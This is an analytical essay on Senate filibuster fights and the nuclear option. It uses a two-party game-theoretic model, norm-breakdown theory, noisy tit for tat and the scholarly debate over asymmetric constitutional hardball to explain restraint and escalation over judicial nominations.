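| Date | Actor | Veto used or removed | Stated justification | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2004 | Democratic minority | Filibuster of ten appeals court nominees | Nominees outside the judicial mainstream | Republican threat to use the nuclear option |
| May 2005 | Republican majority | Threat to remove the filibuster for judges | The Constitution requires only a majority to confirm | Agreement of fourteen senators |
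| 2009–2012 | Republican minority | Filibusters and delay of judicial and executive nominees | Democrats had set the precedent under Bush; objections to particular nominees and agencies | Truces of January 2011 and January 2013 |
| February–July 2013 | Republican minority | Filibusters of executive nominees | Objections to nominees and to the agencies they would lead | Democratic threat to use the nuclear option, then the July truce |
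| October–November 2013 | Republican minority | Filibuster of three D.C. Circuit nominees | The court had too little work; Democrats had made the same argument in 2006 | Nuclear option |
| November 21, 2013 | Democratic majority | Removed the 60-vote threshold for all nominations except to the Supreme Court | Unprecedented obstruction of Obama's nominees | Republicans withheld unanimous consent |
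| 2015–2016 | Republican majority | Used control of the committee and schedule to slow confirmations | Obama had already appointed many judges | Democratic protests, with no procedural remedy |
| February 2016–January 2017 | Republican majority | Refused to consider Garland | Voters should have a say through the presidential election | Filibuster of Gorsuch |
| April 6, 2017 | Democratic minority | Filibuster of Gorsuch | Objections to the nominee; Republicans had denied the seat to Garland | Nuclear option |
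| April 6, 2017 | Republican majority | Removed the 60-vote threshold for Supreme Court nominations | The 2013 precedent should cover all nominations | Democrats could no longer block a nominee by filibuster |

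## When restraint pays: a model of two parties taking turns in power

Senate majorities complained about filibusters of judges for a decade before one used the nuclear option, and the filibuster on legislation survived both the 2013 and 2017 votes. The usual explanation for this restraint is that a majority expects to be in the minority again. When Democrats considered abolishing the filibuster in the evenly divided Senate of 2021, Mitch McConnell threatened that a later Republican majority would use the same freedom to pass bills Democrats opposed, according to the R Street Institute's *Will Democrats Really Nuke the Filibuster*. Such a threat should work only if the majority expects to lose power fairly soon and to suffer a good deal when it does. A small model shows how soon the loss of power must come and how much harm it must do for the threat to work.

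### The model

The model is a simplified illustration, and its numbers are invented. Two parties compete for control of the Senate over an endless series of periods, such as two-year Congresses. While the veto exists, neither party can pass what the other opposes, and both get 0. The majority can permanently abolish the veto at any time. After that, the majority party gains g in each period and the minority party loses L. Control changes hands from one period to the next with probability q, the turnover probability. Both parties discount the future by a factor d, between 0 and 1, so a gain in the next period is worth d times the same gain now. A patient party has a d close to 1.

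Let V be the value of abolishing the veto to the party in power, and U the value of being in the minority once the veto has gone. Each is the payoff in the present period plus the discounted average of what may follow:

V = g + d[(1 − q)V + qU]

U = −L + d[(1 − q)U + qV]

Adding the equations gives V + U = (g − L)/(1 − d). Subtracting one from the other gives V − U = (g + L)/(1 − d + 2dq). V is half the sum of these two expressions:

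V = ½[(g − L)/(1 − d) + (g + L)/(1 − d + 2dq)]

The term with g − L is the combined effect on both parties of ending the veto. The term with g + L is the advantage of being in power when the veto is abolished, and it shrinks as turnover becomes more likely.

If both parties always keep the veto, each gets 0 forever. A majority that expects its rival to keep the veto therefore has no reason to abolish it when V is 0 or less, which simplifies to:

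d·q·(L − g) ≥ (1 − d)·g

With d = 0.9, g = 1 and L = 1.5, the majority keeps the veto when q is at least 0.22. If a period is one Congress, that means control changes about every nine years. If L is only 1.2, q must be at least 0.56, which means control changes about every three and a half years. Less patient parties keep the veto only if control changes even more often.

| L, when g = 1 | Lowest q that preserves the veto, d = 0.9 | Lowest q that preserves the veto, d = 0.8 |
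|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.56 | None: even certain turnover is not enough |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

### What makes a majority hold back

A majority will keep the veto only if its loss from its opponents' program (L) is greater than its gain from its own (g). If the two are equal, the majority does better by abolishing the veto, because its gains come now and its losses come later, when they count for less.

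There are reasons to think this is often true of legislation. Constant reversals of policy may hurt everyone, whoever is in power. *The Waning and Stability of the Filibuster* (Judd and Rothenberg, 2024) cites McConnell's warning that laws would become "so brittle and reversible" without the filibuster as evidence that senators worry about unstable policy. The gain from ending the filibuster may also be smaller than it looks. *Anticipating the Consequences of Filibuster Reforms* (Fong, 2023) cites research suggesting that many bills would still fail because the House, the president or members of the majority party would stop them.

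Restraint also requires turnover. If q is 0, the majority will never be in the minority and has nothing to fear. For ordinary legislation, turnover is slower than changes in Senate control suggest, because a party also needs the House and the presidency to pass its program. The blog post *Filibuster and Forever* makes this a central objection to the usual explanation. Politicians seem to have short time horizons, and after one party wins all three, its rival will probably need many years to do the same. If the usual explanation is right, a majority is giving up a great deal of power because it fears something remote.

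The model partly supports this objection. If q is only 0.1, L must be at least 2.1 times g when d is 0.9, and 3.5 times g when d is 0.8. A majority could fear its opponents that much, but the requirement is demanding. If senators look only a few years ahead, something besides turnover probably helps keep the filibuster in place.

The values of g and L affect restraint only through the ratio of L to g. If both double, both sides of the condition double too, so deciding more important questions does not by itself make a Senate less restrained. Acemoglu (2022), in *Political Economy Lecture 16*, derives a similar result for a party choosing between its own favorite policy and the one most voters want. The party can credibly promise the voters' policy if its discount factor is at least pA²/(pA + pB)², where pA and pB appear to measure how far the party in power and its rival are from the voters.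 Doubling both distances leaves this requirement unchanged. Moving only the rival further away makes restraint easier, because the party in power has more to lose by letting the rival into power.

### Abolishing first

The condition for keeping the veto assumes that the rival would keep it too. Suppose instead that the majority is certain its rival will abolish the veto at the first chance. If the majority waits one period, it gives up g and gains nothing, because the veto won't protect it once the rival takes power. If the majority stays in power, it can abolish the veto in the next period, but it has still lost g by waiting. Abolishing first is therefore better for any positive g, however large L is and however likely turnover is.

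With d = 0.9, g = 1, L = 1.5 and q = 0.3, both parties would prefer to keep the veto forever, which is worth 0 to each. Abolishing it now is worth −0.55 to the majority, while leaving it for the rival to abolish on taking power is worth −3.25. A majority that expects its rival to abolish the veto will therefore do so first, even though it would rather the veto survived. This kind of pre-emption became an argument in the 2026 debate over the legislative filibuster.

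Suppose the majority thinks the rival will either abolish the veto at its first chance or never do so. With the same numbers, the majority should abolish the veto first if it thinks the chance that the rival will do so is above about 17 percent. If L is 2 instead of 1.5, that threshold rises to about 50 percent. When a veto only just satisfies the condition for restraint, a fairly mild suspicion can therefore lead the majority to abolish it, even if the suspicion is wrong.

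Threats to retaliate can therefore discourage a majority from abolishing the veto or encourage it to do so, depending on how a party words them. The R Street Institute's *Nothing is inevitable in politics, even in the Senate* argues that a minority can deter a majority from using the nuclear option by credibly threatening to retaliate. That is right if the threat is conditional, as McConnell's was in 2021. But if the majority concludes that the other party will abolish the veto whatever happens, the threat gives it a reason to abolish it first.

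### How much blocking a majority will bear

So far g has been a fixed number, but the minority can change it. The more the minority blocks, the more the majority gains by ending the veto. Solving the condition for g gives the most the majority will tolerate:

g ≤ dqL/(1 − d + dq)

With d = 0.9, q = 0.3 and L = 1.5, the limit is 1.09. The minority keeps its veto if its blocking makes g equal to 1, but loses it if it blocks enough to raise g to 1.1. If L is 2, the limit rises to 1.46, so the minority can block much more without losing its veto.

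The minority cannot observe this limit, which depends on how patient the majority is, how likely it thinks it is to lose power, and how much it fears the other party. If the minority guesses too low, it gives up fights it could have won, and if it guesses too high, it loses the veto. Its best choice usually carries some risk of losing the veto, so the veto can end even though neither party wanted it to and both acted rationally. Wallner's *On Parliamentary War* also treats changes in Senate procedure as the outcome of bargaining, and uses this to explain why majorities long tolerated filibusters that defeated their agendas and why Democrats stopped doing so in 2013.

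Heavier blocking may also raise L, because a majority that plans to block just as much when it is next in the minority has more to lose from abolition. If g and L rise in proportion, restraint is no weaker than before. Blocking is most dangerous to restraint when the majority doubts that it could ever use the veto in a similar way. The D.C. Circuit dispute of 2013 gave Democrats some reason for such doubt, although Republicans claimed to be following the Democrats' own example.

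Minorities sometimes hold back for a reason unrelated to abolition. Fong gives an example based on a proposed rule that would let 49 senators delay a bill for up to 23 days but not stop it. The majority wants four bills and has 46 days. If the minority delays every bill as long as possible, the majority passes the two it values most, and the payoffs are 17 for the majority and −22 for the minority. If the minority instead lets the two bills it dislikes least pass in 11 days each, the majority has time to pass one of its favorites as well, and the payoffs are 18 and −20. Both sides gain, and neither needs to trust the other for long, because they can write the deal into a unanimous consent agreement. Such restraint comes from the shortage of floor time and would continue even if the Senate abolished the 60-vote threshold.

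### Deterrence when the parties have unequal opportunities

Published models of restraint make richer assumptions. In *Democracy by Deterrence*, Helmke, Kroeger and Paine study parties that can lawfully tilt elections in their own favor, for example by gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to help one side). They assume that both parties obey the constitution as courts interpret it, but that it leaves a lot of room for tilting. If restraint breaks down, each party will tilt elections as far as the law allows, so the legal limits determine what each can expect. When the limits are about equal, both parties hold back because each fears the other's reply. When one party can go much further, it has little to fear and deterrence fails.

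A constitution that never mentions parties can still treat them unequally, because the law may leave some groups of voters more exposed than others. City voters, for example, are easier to pack into a few districts. This makes little difference while both parties draw support from the cities, but it matters a great deal once most city voters support one party. Helmke and colleagues call this shift sorting, and they argue that it has given Republicans more legal room than Democrats to gerrymander and to restrict voting. They support the argument with state-level data but do not claim to rule out other explanations. In the University of Rochester's *Why don’t all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?*, Kroeger adds that Republicans would gain less from these tactics if race and party were less closely linked.

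The illustrative model gives a similar result if the parties have different prospects of holding power. With d = 0.9, g = 1 and L = 1.5 as before, suppose one party loses control with probability 0.2 when it has the majority and regains it with probability 0.4 when it does not, so that it governs two-thirds of the time. That party is better off abolishing the veto. Its rival would prefer both to keep it, but can foresee what the stronger party will do and so has reason to abolish the veto first, whenever it gets the chance. *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies* (Helmke and Paine 2022) makes the general point that forbearance takes two parties, while hardball needs "one party to defect".

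Unequal opportunity explains gerrymandering better than it explains the Senate votes of 2013 and 2017. Any Senate majority has the same power to set a precedent, and both parties have used it. Helmke and Paine argue that the Senate's equal representation of states increasingly favors Republicans, because rural voters have sorted into that party. But they acknowledge that Democrats held a narrow majority at the time of writing, and that control of the Senate had changed far more often in the previous four decades than in most of the early and middle twentieth century. Such an advantage may have affected what senators expected, but Democrats, the party it supposedly hurts, were the first to abolish a filibuster.

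Retaliation is also easier in the Senate than in redistricting. To answer a gerrymander, a party has to draw its own, which state law or geography may prevent. After the Senate abolishes a filibuster, the other party only has to win a majority and use the new rule. That makes the threat of retaliation credible, which should make deterrence stronger in the Senate.

Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, explains restraint without relying on retaliation by the other party. He defines forbearance as avoiding acts that follow democracy's rules when not everyone knows that they do. Some citizens resist such acts and others go along, and each group starts to suspect that the other cares only about its party. This makes it harder for citizens to unite against a real abuse of power later. On this account, abolishing the filibuster by a unanimous vote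 would do no harm, while a party-line vote that half the country regards as cheating might do a lot. But the harm falls mainly on the public, so it gives a self-interested majority less reason to hold back than the prospect of its own defeat does.

### Compromise when power alternates

The illustrative model allows only two outcomes, deadlock or one party getting its way. Dixit, Grossman and Gul, in *A Theory of Political Compromise*, allow anything in between. In each of infinitely many periods, two parties divide a pie of fixed size, and the party in power has the final say. Each party's strength follows a Markov process, so the chances of the next state depend only on the present one. The parties cannot sign a binding agreement, so the one in power shares the pie only because it expects its rival to do the same later.

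The published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), finds that under the best arrangement the parties can sustain, the share of the party in power depends on its present strength and on whether it has been stronger at any point since it last took office. The likely reason is that a party is most tempted to take everything when it is strongest, so the arrangement must offer it more then to keep it cooperating. It does not have to give back that larger share as soon as its strength declines.

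They also find that supermajority requirements, which people adopt to limit the use of power, can lead to less compromise. The illustrative model suggests that this happens because a rule that protects the minority makes losing power less painful. The party in power then has less to fear from a breakdown of cooperation, and so less reason to share. This counts against the common defense of the filibuster as a source of compromise, but it shows only that such rules can backfire. The result also concerns how parties divide the benefits under a supermajority rule, and does not explain why a majority would keep a rule it could abolish.

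### Whether abolition can be reversed

Abolition is not permanent in reality, since a later majority could restore the 60-vote threshold with another precedent. In the model, restraint would disappear if the next majority always restored the veto. A party could then abolish the veto, collect g until it lost power, and get the veto back just when it needed protection. Abolition would be worth g/(1 − d + dq), which is positive for any positive g. The majority holds back only because it expects its rival to keep the new rule and use it.

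A new majority has good reason not to restore the veto. It would give up g for as long as it held power, in return for protection that the other party could remove at its next opportunity. Republicans, for example, kept the 2013 precedent after they won the Senate. They would have given up little by restoring the higher threshold while a Democratic president was making the nominations, but much more after January 2017. Treating abolition as permanent is therefore a reasonable simplification, at least as long as neither side trusts the other to leave a restored rule in place.

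A simple majority can repeal a law that a simple majority passed, which reduces both g and L. If it reduces them equally, the result doesn't change. A judge with life tenure, by contrast, stays on the court after control of the Senate changes.

### Parties are not single actors

The more serious objection is that the model treats each party as one person. When the majority is narrow, one or two reluctant senators can decide whether it uses the nuclear option, and their reasons may differ from their party's.

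Krehbiel and Krehbiel (2023), in *The Manchin Paradox*, ask why Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat whose vote often decided whether a bill could pass by simple majority, wanted to keep the filibuster, which made his vote less decisive. Gilson (2023), in *How Game Theory Explains Joe Manchin’s Defense of the Filibuster*, illustrates their answer with a spending bill. The Democratic leader, Charles Schumer, wants to spend $10 billion and controls what comes to the floor. Manchin's ideal is $4 billion, and he prefers any amount under $8 billion to no spending. Under simple majority rule, Schumer can propose slightly less than $8 billion and Manchin will vote for it, though he is hardly better off than with nothing. If the bill needs 60 votes, Schumer must also win over moderate Republicans, so he proposes about $6 billion, which Manchin prefers even though his vote is no longer the deciding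 one.

This explanation would hold even if q were 0 and Democrats expected to govern forever, because the filibuster protects Manchin from his own leader. In the illustrative model, g can be positive for a party as a whole but negative for the few members whose votes it needs. The explanation could also account for why the filibuster survives when politicians think only a few years ahead, which *Filibuster and Forever* presents as a puzzle. A reader commenting on that post suggests another possibility, that some senators like having an excuse not to pass what their party's base demands.

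The argument has limits, because the filibuster benefits moderates in the majority only when enough members of the other party will accept a deal close to what those moderates want. Fong shows this with an imaginary Senate voting on whether to raise a minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Without a filibuster, an extreme majority leader can pass $12 with 55 liberal votes. With one, the leader needs moderate conservatives and must settle for $11, which the moderate liberals prefer. But if there are only two moderate conservatives, no increase can get 60 votes, and every liberal would be better off without the filibuster. If moderate conservatives will accept no more than $9, the moderate liberals might also do better to abolish the filibuster and take $12.

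Divisions within the minority make restraint harder. Gregory Koger, a political scientist and author of a book on filibustering, asked in Washington Monthly (2013) why Republicans kept blocking nominees when they clearly understood that Democrats would respond by changing the rules. In his model, the majority decides what to propose, the minority decides whether to filibuster, and the majority then chooses whether to give up, seek cloture, wait the minority out or change the rules. A minority that looked ahead and cared only about results would have let the nominees through and kept its veto for later. Koger argues that senators also care about how people outside the Senate will judge them. Any Republican senator could start a filibuster, and those who refused to support it risked having conservative activists call them traitors. Republicans as a group might have been better off holding back,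 but no senator wanted to take the blame for it.

Gibbs (2023) models this motive formally, with each party bargaining over policy while its core primary voters watch and form an opinion of it. In his summary for the LSE, *Senators use obstructions like the filibuster to signal policy priorities* (2024), he notes that senators spend time and effort even on bills that have no chance, and that the common explanation is that they want to show their base what matters to them. If blocking earns such rewards, a minority may go past the majority's limit even when it knows exactly where that limit is. Koger also doubted that politicians care much about results more than three years away. If he is right, d is low for both parties, and the prospect of someday confirming their own nominees by simple majority would have given Republicans little reason either to provoke the change or to avoid it.

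## Disputes over who broke the rule first

In the model of two parties taking turns in power, each party sees exactly what the other has done. That is realistic when a majority abolishes a veto, because the Senate votes on it in public. It is less realistic when a minority overuses a veto, because senators can disagree about how many filibusters are too many. The Senate can settle a dispute about a written rule by a vote, but nobody has the authority to settle a dispute about what senators informally expect of one another.

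Tamir (2021), in *Constitutional Norm Entrepreneuring*, explains this gap with a distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Primary rules govern how people behave, while secondary rules govern how people recognize and change the primary rules and decide whether someone has broken one. Hart thought a society with only primary rules was primitive, and Tamir thinks constitutional norms are primitive in the same sense. He argues that politicians can partly make up for this with strategies for changing or defending norms. But the politicians who use them are parties to the dispute, so they are a poor substitute for a judge.

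It can even be unclear whether a norm exists. In recent decades presidents have chosen Supreme Court nominees who were already judges, mostly graduates of Harvard or Yale. In *The Role of Norms in Our Constitutional Order*, Whittington doubts that this routine is a norm, because few people would call breaking it an abuse of trust. Exceptions also make norms harder to identify. Members of the Electoral College pledge to vote for a particular candidate, and throughout American history a few have broken the pledge, including seven in 2016. Their votes could be violations of a norm that still holds or evidence that it never did. Whittington thinks most electors feel bound, but he treats this as a question for research.

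### How norms break down

Chafetz and Pozen (2018), in *How Constitutional Norms Break Down*, describe three ways in which a norm can lose its force.

A norm is destroyed when someone openly defies it and it ceases to exist, at least for a while. One example is President Franklin Roosevelt, who won a third term in 1940 and then a fourth, although no president since George Washington had served more than two.

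In decomposition, officials claim to follow the norm but interpret it so loosely that it gradually stops restraining them. Government lawyers once treated the written opinions of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel as final on legal questions within the executive branch. According to research that Chafetz and Pozen cite, informal groups of lawyers from several agencies have taken over much of that work, though nobody ever decided to abandon the old practice.

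In displacement, law replaces a norm, often because people fear the norm is failing. After Roosevelt, the Twenty-Second Amendment wrote the two-term limit into the Constitution.

Most cases fall between destruction and decomposition. The two-term norm was already becoming unclear before Roosevelt broke it, because people disagreed about partial and nonconsecutive terms. Clear cases of destruction are rare, and Chafetz and Pozen think this is because politicians expect to be punished for breaking norms. Politicians therefore describe whatever they do as consistent with past practice, while their opponents call it unprecedented. Both descriptions may be plausible, because each side can choose which parts of the past to use for comparison.

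A norm can decompose through changes in its content, in whom it covers, or in the exceptions it allows. Chafetz and Pozen use the filibuster to illustrate a change in content. Senators once saw the filibuster as a last resort, and both parties still condemn its "excessive" use. But over many years, separate decisions by many senators changed what counted as excessive, until the norm had nearly collapsed. Chafetz and Pozen say they have not done the historical work needed to prove this account.

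Chafetz and Pozen argue that decomposition, the quiet reinterpretation of a norm, is often more dangerous than open defiance when the norm is worth keeping. Defiance attracts attention, so the person responsible has to justify it, and opponents can respond through the press, the courts, Congress or elections. Decomposition may have the same result without anyone organizing against it. The argument depends on working elections, a strong press and civil society, and no single body holding all the power. Chafetz and Pozen also accept that open defiance sometimes succeeds, and that polarization may make success more likely. Their main evidence, the resistance to President Trump's early breaches of norms, covers only his first year and a half in office. They warned that his reelection might overturn some norms permanently, and he won a second term in 2024.

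The Senate's experience supports only part of the argument. The gradual increase in filibusters fits it well, because the public had no single moment at which to object. The nuclear option of 2013 was open defiance, and Republicans responded with outrage and delay. Yet they kept the new precedent when they won the majority, so publicity did not restore the old rule.

### "Extraordinary circumstances" and the precedents of 2016

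The 2005 agreement among fourteen senators shows how an exception can weaken a norm. It let each signer decide when "extraordinary circumstances" justified a filibuster, so a signer could filibuster a nominee and sincerely claim to be keeping the agreement.

Senators kept using the agreement's language after it expired, as Harry Reid did in describing the truce of January 2013. By that autumn Republicans were filibustering three D.C. Circuit nominees, arguing that the court had too little work, an objection that applied to anyone the president might choose. It is hard to say when, between 2005 and 2013, someone broke the understanding. Republicans could say that the agreement no longer bound anyone, or that Democrats had made the same argument about the same court in 2006, while Democrats could say that the rule was meaningless if an exception covered every possible nominee.

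The 2016 dispute over the Senate's refusal to act on Merrick Garland's Supreme Court nomination was about how broadly to define the precedent. *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* cites two law professors, Robin Kar and Jason Mazzone, who studied earlier Supreme Court vacancies. They found that the Senate had never deliberately passed one president's power to fill a seat to an unknown successor, except when the president's status as the most recently elected president was in doubt. Defenders of the refusal also counted nominations to lower courts and executive posts, many of which the Senate had declined to act on, and they saw no reason to treat the Supreme Court differently.

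The 1968 filibuster of Abe Fortas resembles the blocking of Merrick Garland in 2016 in its suspected purpose, to save a seat for the next president. But Earl Warren had not yet left the Court in 1968, so there was no vacancy, and senators voted on whether to end debate, which they never did for Garland. Whether Fortas is a precedent for 2016 depends on which of these features matters, and the Senate has no procedure for deciding that.

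The refusal to consider Garland was as public as open defiance, but its supporters called it consistent with past practice. Publicity forced Republicans to explain themselves, as Chafetz and Pozen would predict. Garland still did not get a hearing, because Republicans could wait for an election, which they won.

### The argument from prior breach

Nobody can rule on when an understanding broke down, so each side can choose its own starting point. Mark Tushnet observed in 2012 that each side usually claims the other broke the understanding first. *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* quotes his description of the earlier breach, which "is said to have destroyed the implicit understandings already". If those understandings no longer exist, the side now accused of breaking them could not have done so.

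In the fight over judges, claims about who broke the rule first range from the filibuster of Neil Gorsuch in 2017 back to the treatment of Bill Clinton's nominees. Many Republicans go back further, to 1987, when Senate Democrats defeated Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court. Thirty years later, the law professors Steven Calabresi and Shams Hirji cited Bork's treatment when they defended a plan to create many new federal judgeships, which critics called court-packing.

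People who agree on the dates can still disagree about who was more to blame. *Constitutional Hardball Yes, Asymmetric Not So Much* (Bernstein, 2018) compares the Democrats' refusal to allow a vote on Miguel Estrada with the Republicans' later refusal to allow one on Garland. Garland's case may matter more because the Supreme Court is more important, or Estrada's may because it came first and weakened the norm that might have protected Garland.

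A party can use the other side's earlier breach of a norm to justify two different responses. It may say it is punishing the breach, which implies that the norm still exists and that both sides should return to it. Or it may say the norm is dead, so it is free to do as it likes from now on. Either response can produce the same filibuster, but only punishment leaves open the possibility of restoring the norm. Politicians often leave it unclear which they mean, and their opponents have reason to assume the worse of the two.

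### Tit for tat when one side misreads a move

Game theorists study this kind of exchange with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Tit for tat is a strategy that begins by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. Two players who use it will keep cooperating as long as neither makes a mistake.

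Suppose two parties both use tit for tat. C means a party holds back, and D means it breaches the norm. In round 3 Party A holds back, but Party B mistakes this for a breach. The last two columns show the same misunderstanding when each party has a one-in-three chance of letting an apparent breach go unpunished.

| Round | Party A, tit for tat | Party B, tit for tat | Party A, forgiving | Party B, forgiving |
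|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | C |
| 2 | C | C | C | C |
| 3 | C, misread as D | C | C, misread as D | C |
| 4 | C | D | C | D |
| 5 | D | C | D | C |
| 6 | C | D | C | C, lets the breach pass |
| 7 | D | C | C | C |
| 8 | C | D | C | C |

Under plain tit for tat, the parties take turns punishing each other until another mistake interrupts them. Party A held back through round 4, so it honestly believes that Party B started the fight, while Party B honestly believes that it was answering a breach in round 3. In the forgiving version, chance decides when the exchange ends. On average, one misreading leads to two breaches before a party lets one pass, as happens here.

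A short calculation shows how much this matters over many rounds. Suppose each party misreads the other's move with probability e, and forgives an apparent breach with probability f. In the long run, the share of each party's moves that are breaches, p, satisfies

p = (1 − f)[p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e]

The expression in square brackets is the chance of seeing a breach, whether a real one or an imagined one. Solving for p gives

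p = (1 − f)e / [1 − (1 − f)(1 − 2e)]

Without forgiveness, p is one-half, so two parties that both want to cooperate end up breaching half the time. This is true however rare mistakes are, as long as they sometimes happen.

This version assumes that a party is as likely to overlook a real breach as to imagine one. Partisans probably make the second mistake more often. *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* points to research on "partyism", the readiness to believe bad things about members of the other party. Counting cloture motions as filibusters can also record breaches that never happened. Senate Republicans made this complaint in 2012, when they blamed claims of "excessive" filibusters on the majority leader's unnecessary motions. If parties only ever mistake restraint for a breach, the equation becomes

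p = (1 − f)[p + (1 − p)e]

and without forgiveness p rises to 1, so that cooperation eventually disappears.

| Chance of forgiving an apparent breach | Share of breaches, 1% misread in either direction | Share of breaches, 1% of restraint misread as a breach | Share of breaches, 10% of restraint misread as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 3 | 2% | 2% | 17% |

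A little forgiveness therefore goes a long way when mistakes are rare, but parties that often misread each other need much more of it.

A rival can exploit forgiveness. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 3 points when both cooperate, 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 when both defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector. A single breach therefore gains 2 points. If the other side punishes it once while the offender returns to cooperation, the offender loses 3. Breaching brings no net gain on average if at least two in three breaches are punished, so a party can safely forgive about one in three.

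Nowak and Sigmund (1992), in *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations*, arrived at the same level of generosity by simulating a population in which more successful strategies spread. Tit for tat helped cooperation start among players who mostly defected, but a more generous version that forgave about a third of defections then replaced it. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also found that a generous version did very well against players who had not adapted to errors. A "contrite" version did better against players who had adapted. A contrite player who defects by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating.

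Contrition is unlikely to help much in the Senate because it depends on a player knowing that it made the mistake. In the table, Party A did nothing wrong and Party B thinks it was only responding, so neither sees anything to be sorry for. Generosity is more useful because it does not require the parties to agree on who was at fault. The 2005 agreement worked somewhat like this, since each group of signers gave something up without having to admit that its side had started the fight.

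The Senate also differs from the game because some moves are hard to reverse. A minority that filibusters one month can hold back the next, so its opponents can still forgive it. But forgiveness has to come before a majority abolishes a veto, because abolition changes the rules for everyone and later majorities have reason to leave them changed.

### Whether one party has played more hardball

In the table, the two parties commit about the same number of breaches, and many accounts of constitutional hardball assume the same of Republicans and Democrats. In *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball*, Joseph Fishkin and David Pozen argue instead that Republicans have played hardball more often and more intensely since the mid-1990s, though both parties have done so, often in response to each other. They begin with the Republican takeover of Congress led by Newt Gingrich, who became Speaker of the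 House in 1995. The table includes some of their examples, which end in early 2018.

| Area | Republican moves | Democratic moves |
|---|---|---|
| Budget and debt | Government shutdowns of 1995–96 and 2013; threats to let the government default on its debt | Three-day shutdown of January 2018 |
| Appointments | Refusal to confirm leaders of two agencies under Obama; refusal to consider Garland | Filibusters of Bush's nominees; pro forma sessions; Obama's recess appointments during such sessions; nuclear option of 2013 |
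| Elections | Redrawing of districts in the middle of a decade; new restrictions on voting | None among the main examples |
| Congressional procedure | Firing of the Senate Parliamentarian in 2001; exclusion of Democrats from talks between the two houses | Use of a budget procedure immune to the filibuster to amend Obama's health care law |
| Congress and the president | Impeachment of Clinton; 1,052 subpoenas from one House committee chairman between 1997 and 2002 | Clinton's claims of executive privilege; Obama's programs to defer deportations |

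Fishkin and Pozen attribute the difference partly to incentives created by outside funders and by safe seats, where a politician's main threat is a challenger from the same party. They also point to beliefs. A shutdown does less political damage to a party that wants a smaller federal government. Many Republican politicians and lawyers also believe that the country has strayed from its true Constitution, which makes an aggressive move look like restoration.

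They know of no good way to count hardball because it takes so many forms, and deciding whether a move qualifies requires a judgment about what the norm was. They admit that their own politics may make them notice Republican examples more readily. They also think Democrats may have played more hardball in the 1930s, so the pattern may be specific to the period. A party that feels it lost an earlier round may play harder in the next.

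Bernstein accepts that Republicans have increasingly played hardball but doubts that they have done so more than Democrats. His main example is government shutdowns, which happen when Congress and the president fail to agree on spending. If Congress passes a spending bill and the president vetoes it, he argues, the president could as easily be blamed for the shutdown. And if Congress is always to blame, then Democrats in Congress caused nine shutdowns under Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush. He also thinks the list underrates Obama's use of executive power, especially the nuclear agreement with Iran, which Obama made despite strong opposition in Congress. Some of these moves answered Republican hardball, but for Bernstein "hardball in response to hardball is still hardball". He also notes that the commentators Fishkin and Pozen cite as agreeing with them are all on the left.

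Shugerman (2019), in *Hardball vs. Beanball*, replies that the earlier shutdowns were trivial. None of the nine lasted more than three days, and the one in 1982 was an accident caused by scheduling conflicts with social events, while the 2018–19 shutdown lasted more than a month. He thinks the larger problem is that "hardball" covers too much. In baseball, hardball is rough but legitimate play, while a beanball is a pitch thrown at the batter's head. He uses "beanball" for fundamentally antidemocratic tactics, such as keeping opponents' supporters from voting or drawing extreme gerrymanders, and argues that Republicans have used them more.

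Fishkin and Pozen (2019), in *Evaluating Constitutional Hardball*, accept much of this but treat beanball as a kind of hardball, because they doubt that anyone can clearly distinguish the two. They compare ending the blue slip with removing lawfully registered voters from the rolls. Ending the blue slip breaks a custom of doubtful democratic value and may damage trust, whereas removing voters undermines the other party's ability to win back power. On this view, the fights over Senate vetoes are among the milder forms of hardball, since the losing side can still win the next election.

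Someone must still judge how Shugerman's distinction applies, because people also disagree about what is antidemocratic. In 2016 Virginia's Democratic governor restored voting rights to about 206,000 people with felony convictions. Republicans called it a move to help Hillary Clinton. Chafetz and Pozen mention the case as one in which Democrats were accused of breaking norms, though they say they find laws that disenfranchise people with felony convictions repugnant.

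Fishkin and Pozen disagree with Bernstein, arguing that both sides can play hardball while one plays it harder. They suggest judging each case by what the sides had done before, what they said they were doing, and how informed observers reacted at the time. Before the 2018–19 shutdown, President Trump said he would be "proud to shut down the government for border security". Democrats then repeatedly passed bills to reopen the government on the existing terms, while he insisted on $5.7 billion for a border wall.

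This test can count against either party. Fishkin and Pozen blame Democrats for the January 2018 shutdown because they were demanding something new, protection for immigrants brought to the country as children. The test is less useful for nominations, where the two sides often disagree about what the existing terms are. In 2013 Republicans wanted to leave three judgeships empty and Democrats wanted to change the cloture threshold, so both were asking for a change.

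Bernstein is right that a list of examples cannot establish how much hardball each party has played overall, since there is no agreed way to weigh a shutdown against a nuclear agreement. But the same problem applies to any claim that the parties are equal. The case for asymmetry is stronger in particular areas than overall, and Fishkin and Pozen think the difference is clearest in threats over the debt and restrictions on voting.

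### The more even record on circuit judges

Fishkin and Pozen say the balance is more even in the obstruction of nominees to the federal appeals courts. They see an unmistakable pattern of tit for tat over judges that began before the mid-1990s, though they think some asymmetry has emerged in that pattern since then.

Whittington (2018), in *Partisanship, Norms, and Federal Judicial Appointments*, similarly describes a Senate that once confirmed lower-court nominees routinely but by then had fought over circuit nominees for nearly a quarter century. Presidents of both parties had trouble filling seats, and changing the Senate's rules did not end the obstruction. According to *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball*, an earlier version of Whittington's study treats the parties fairly evenly but finds such a sharp escalation in the late 1990s that he splits his data into "Pre- and Post-Lewinsky"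 periods, named for the scandal that led to Clinton's impeachment.

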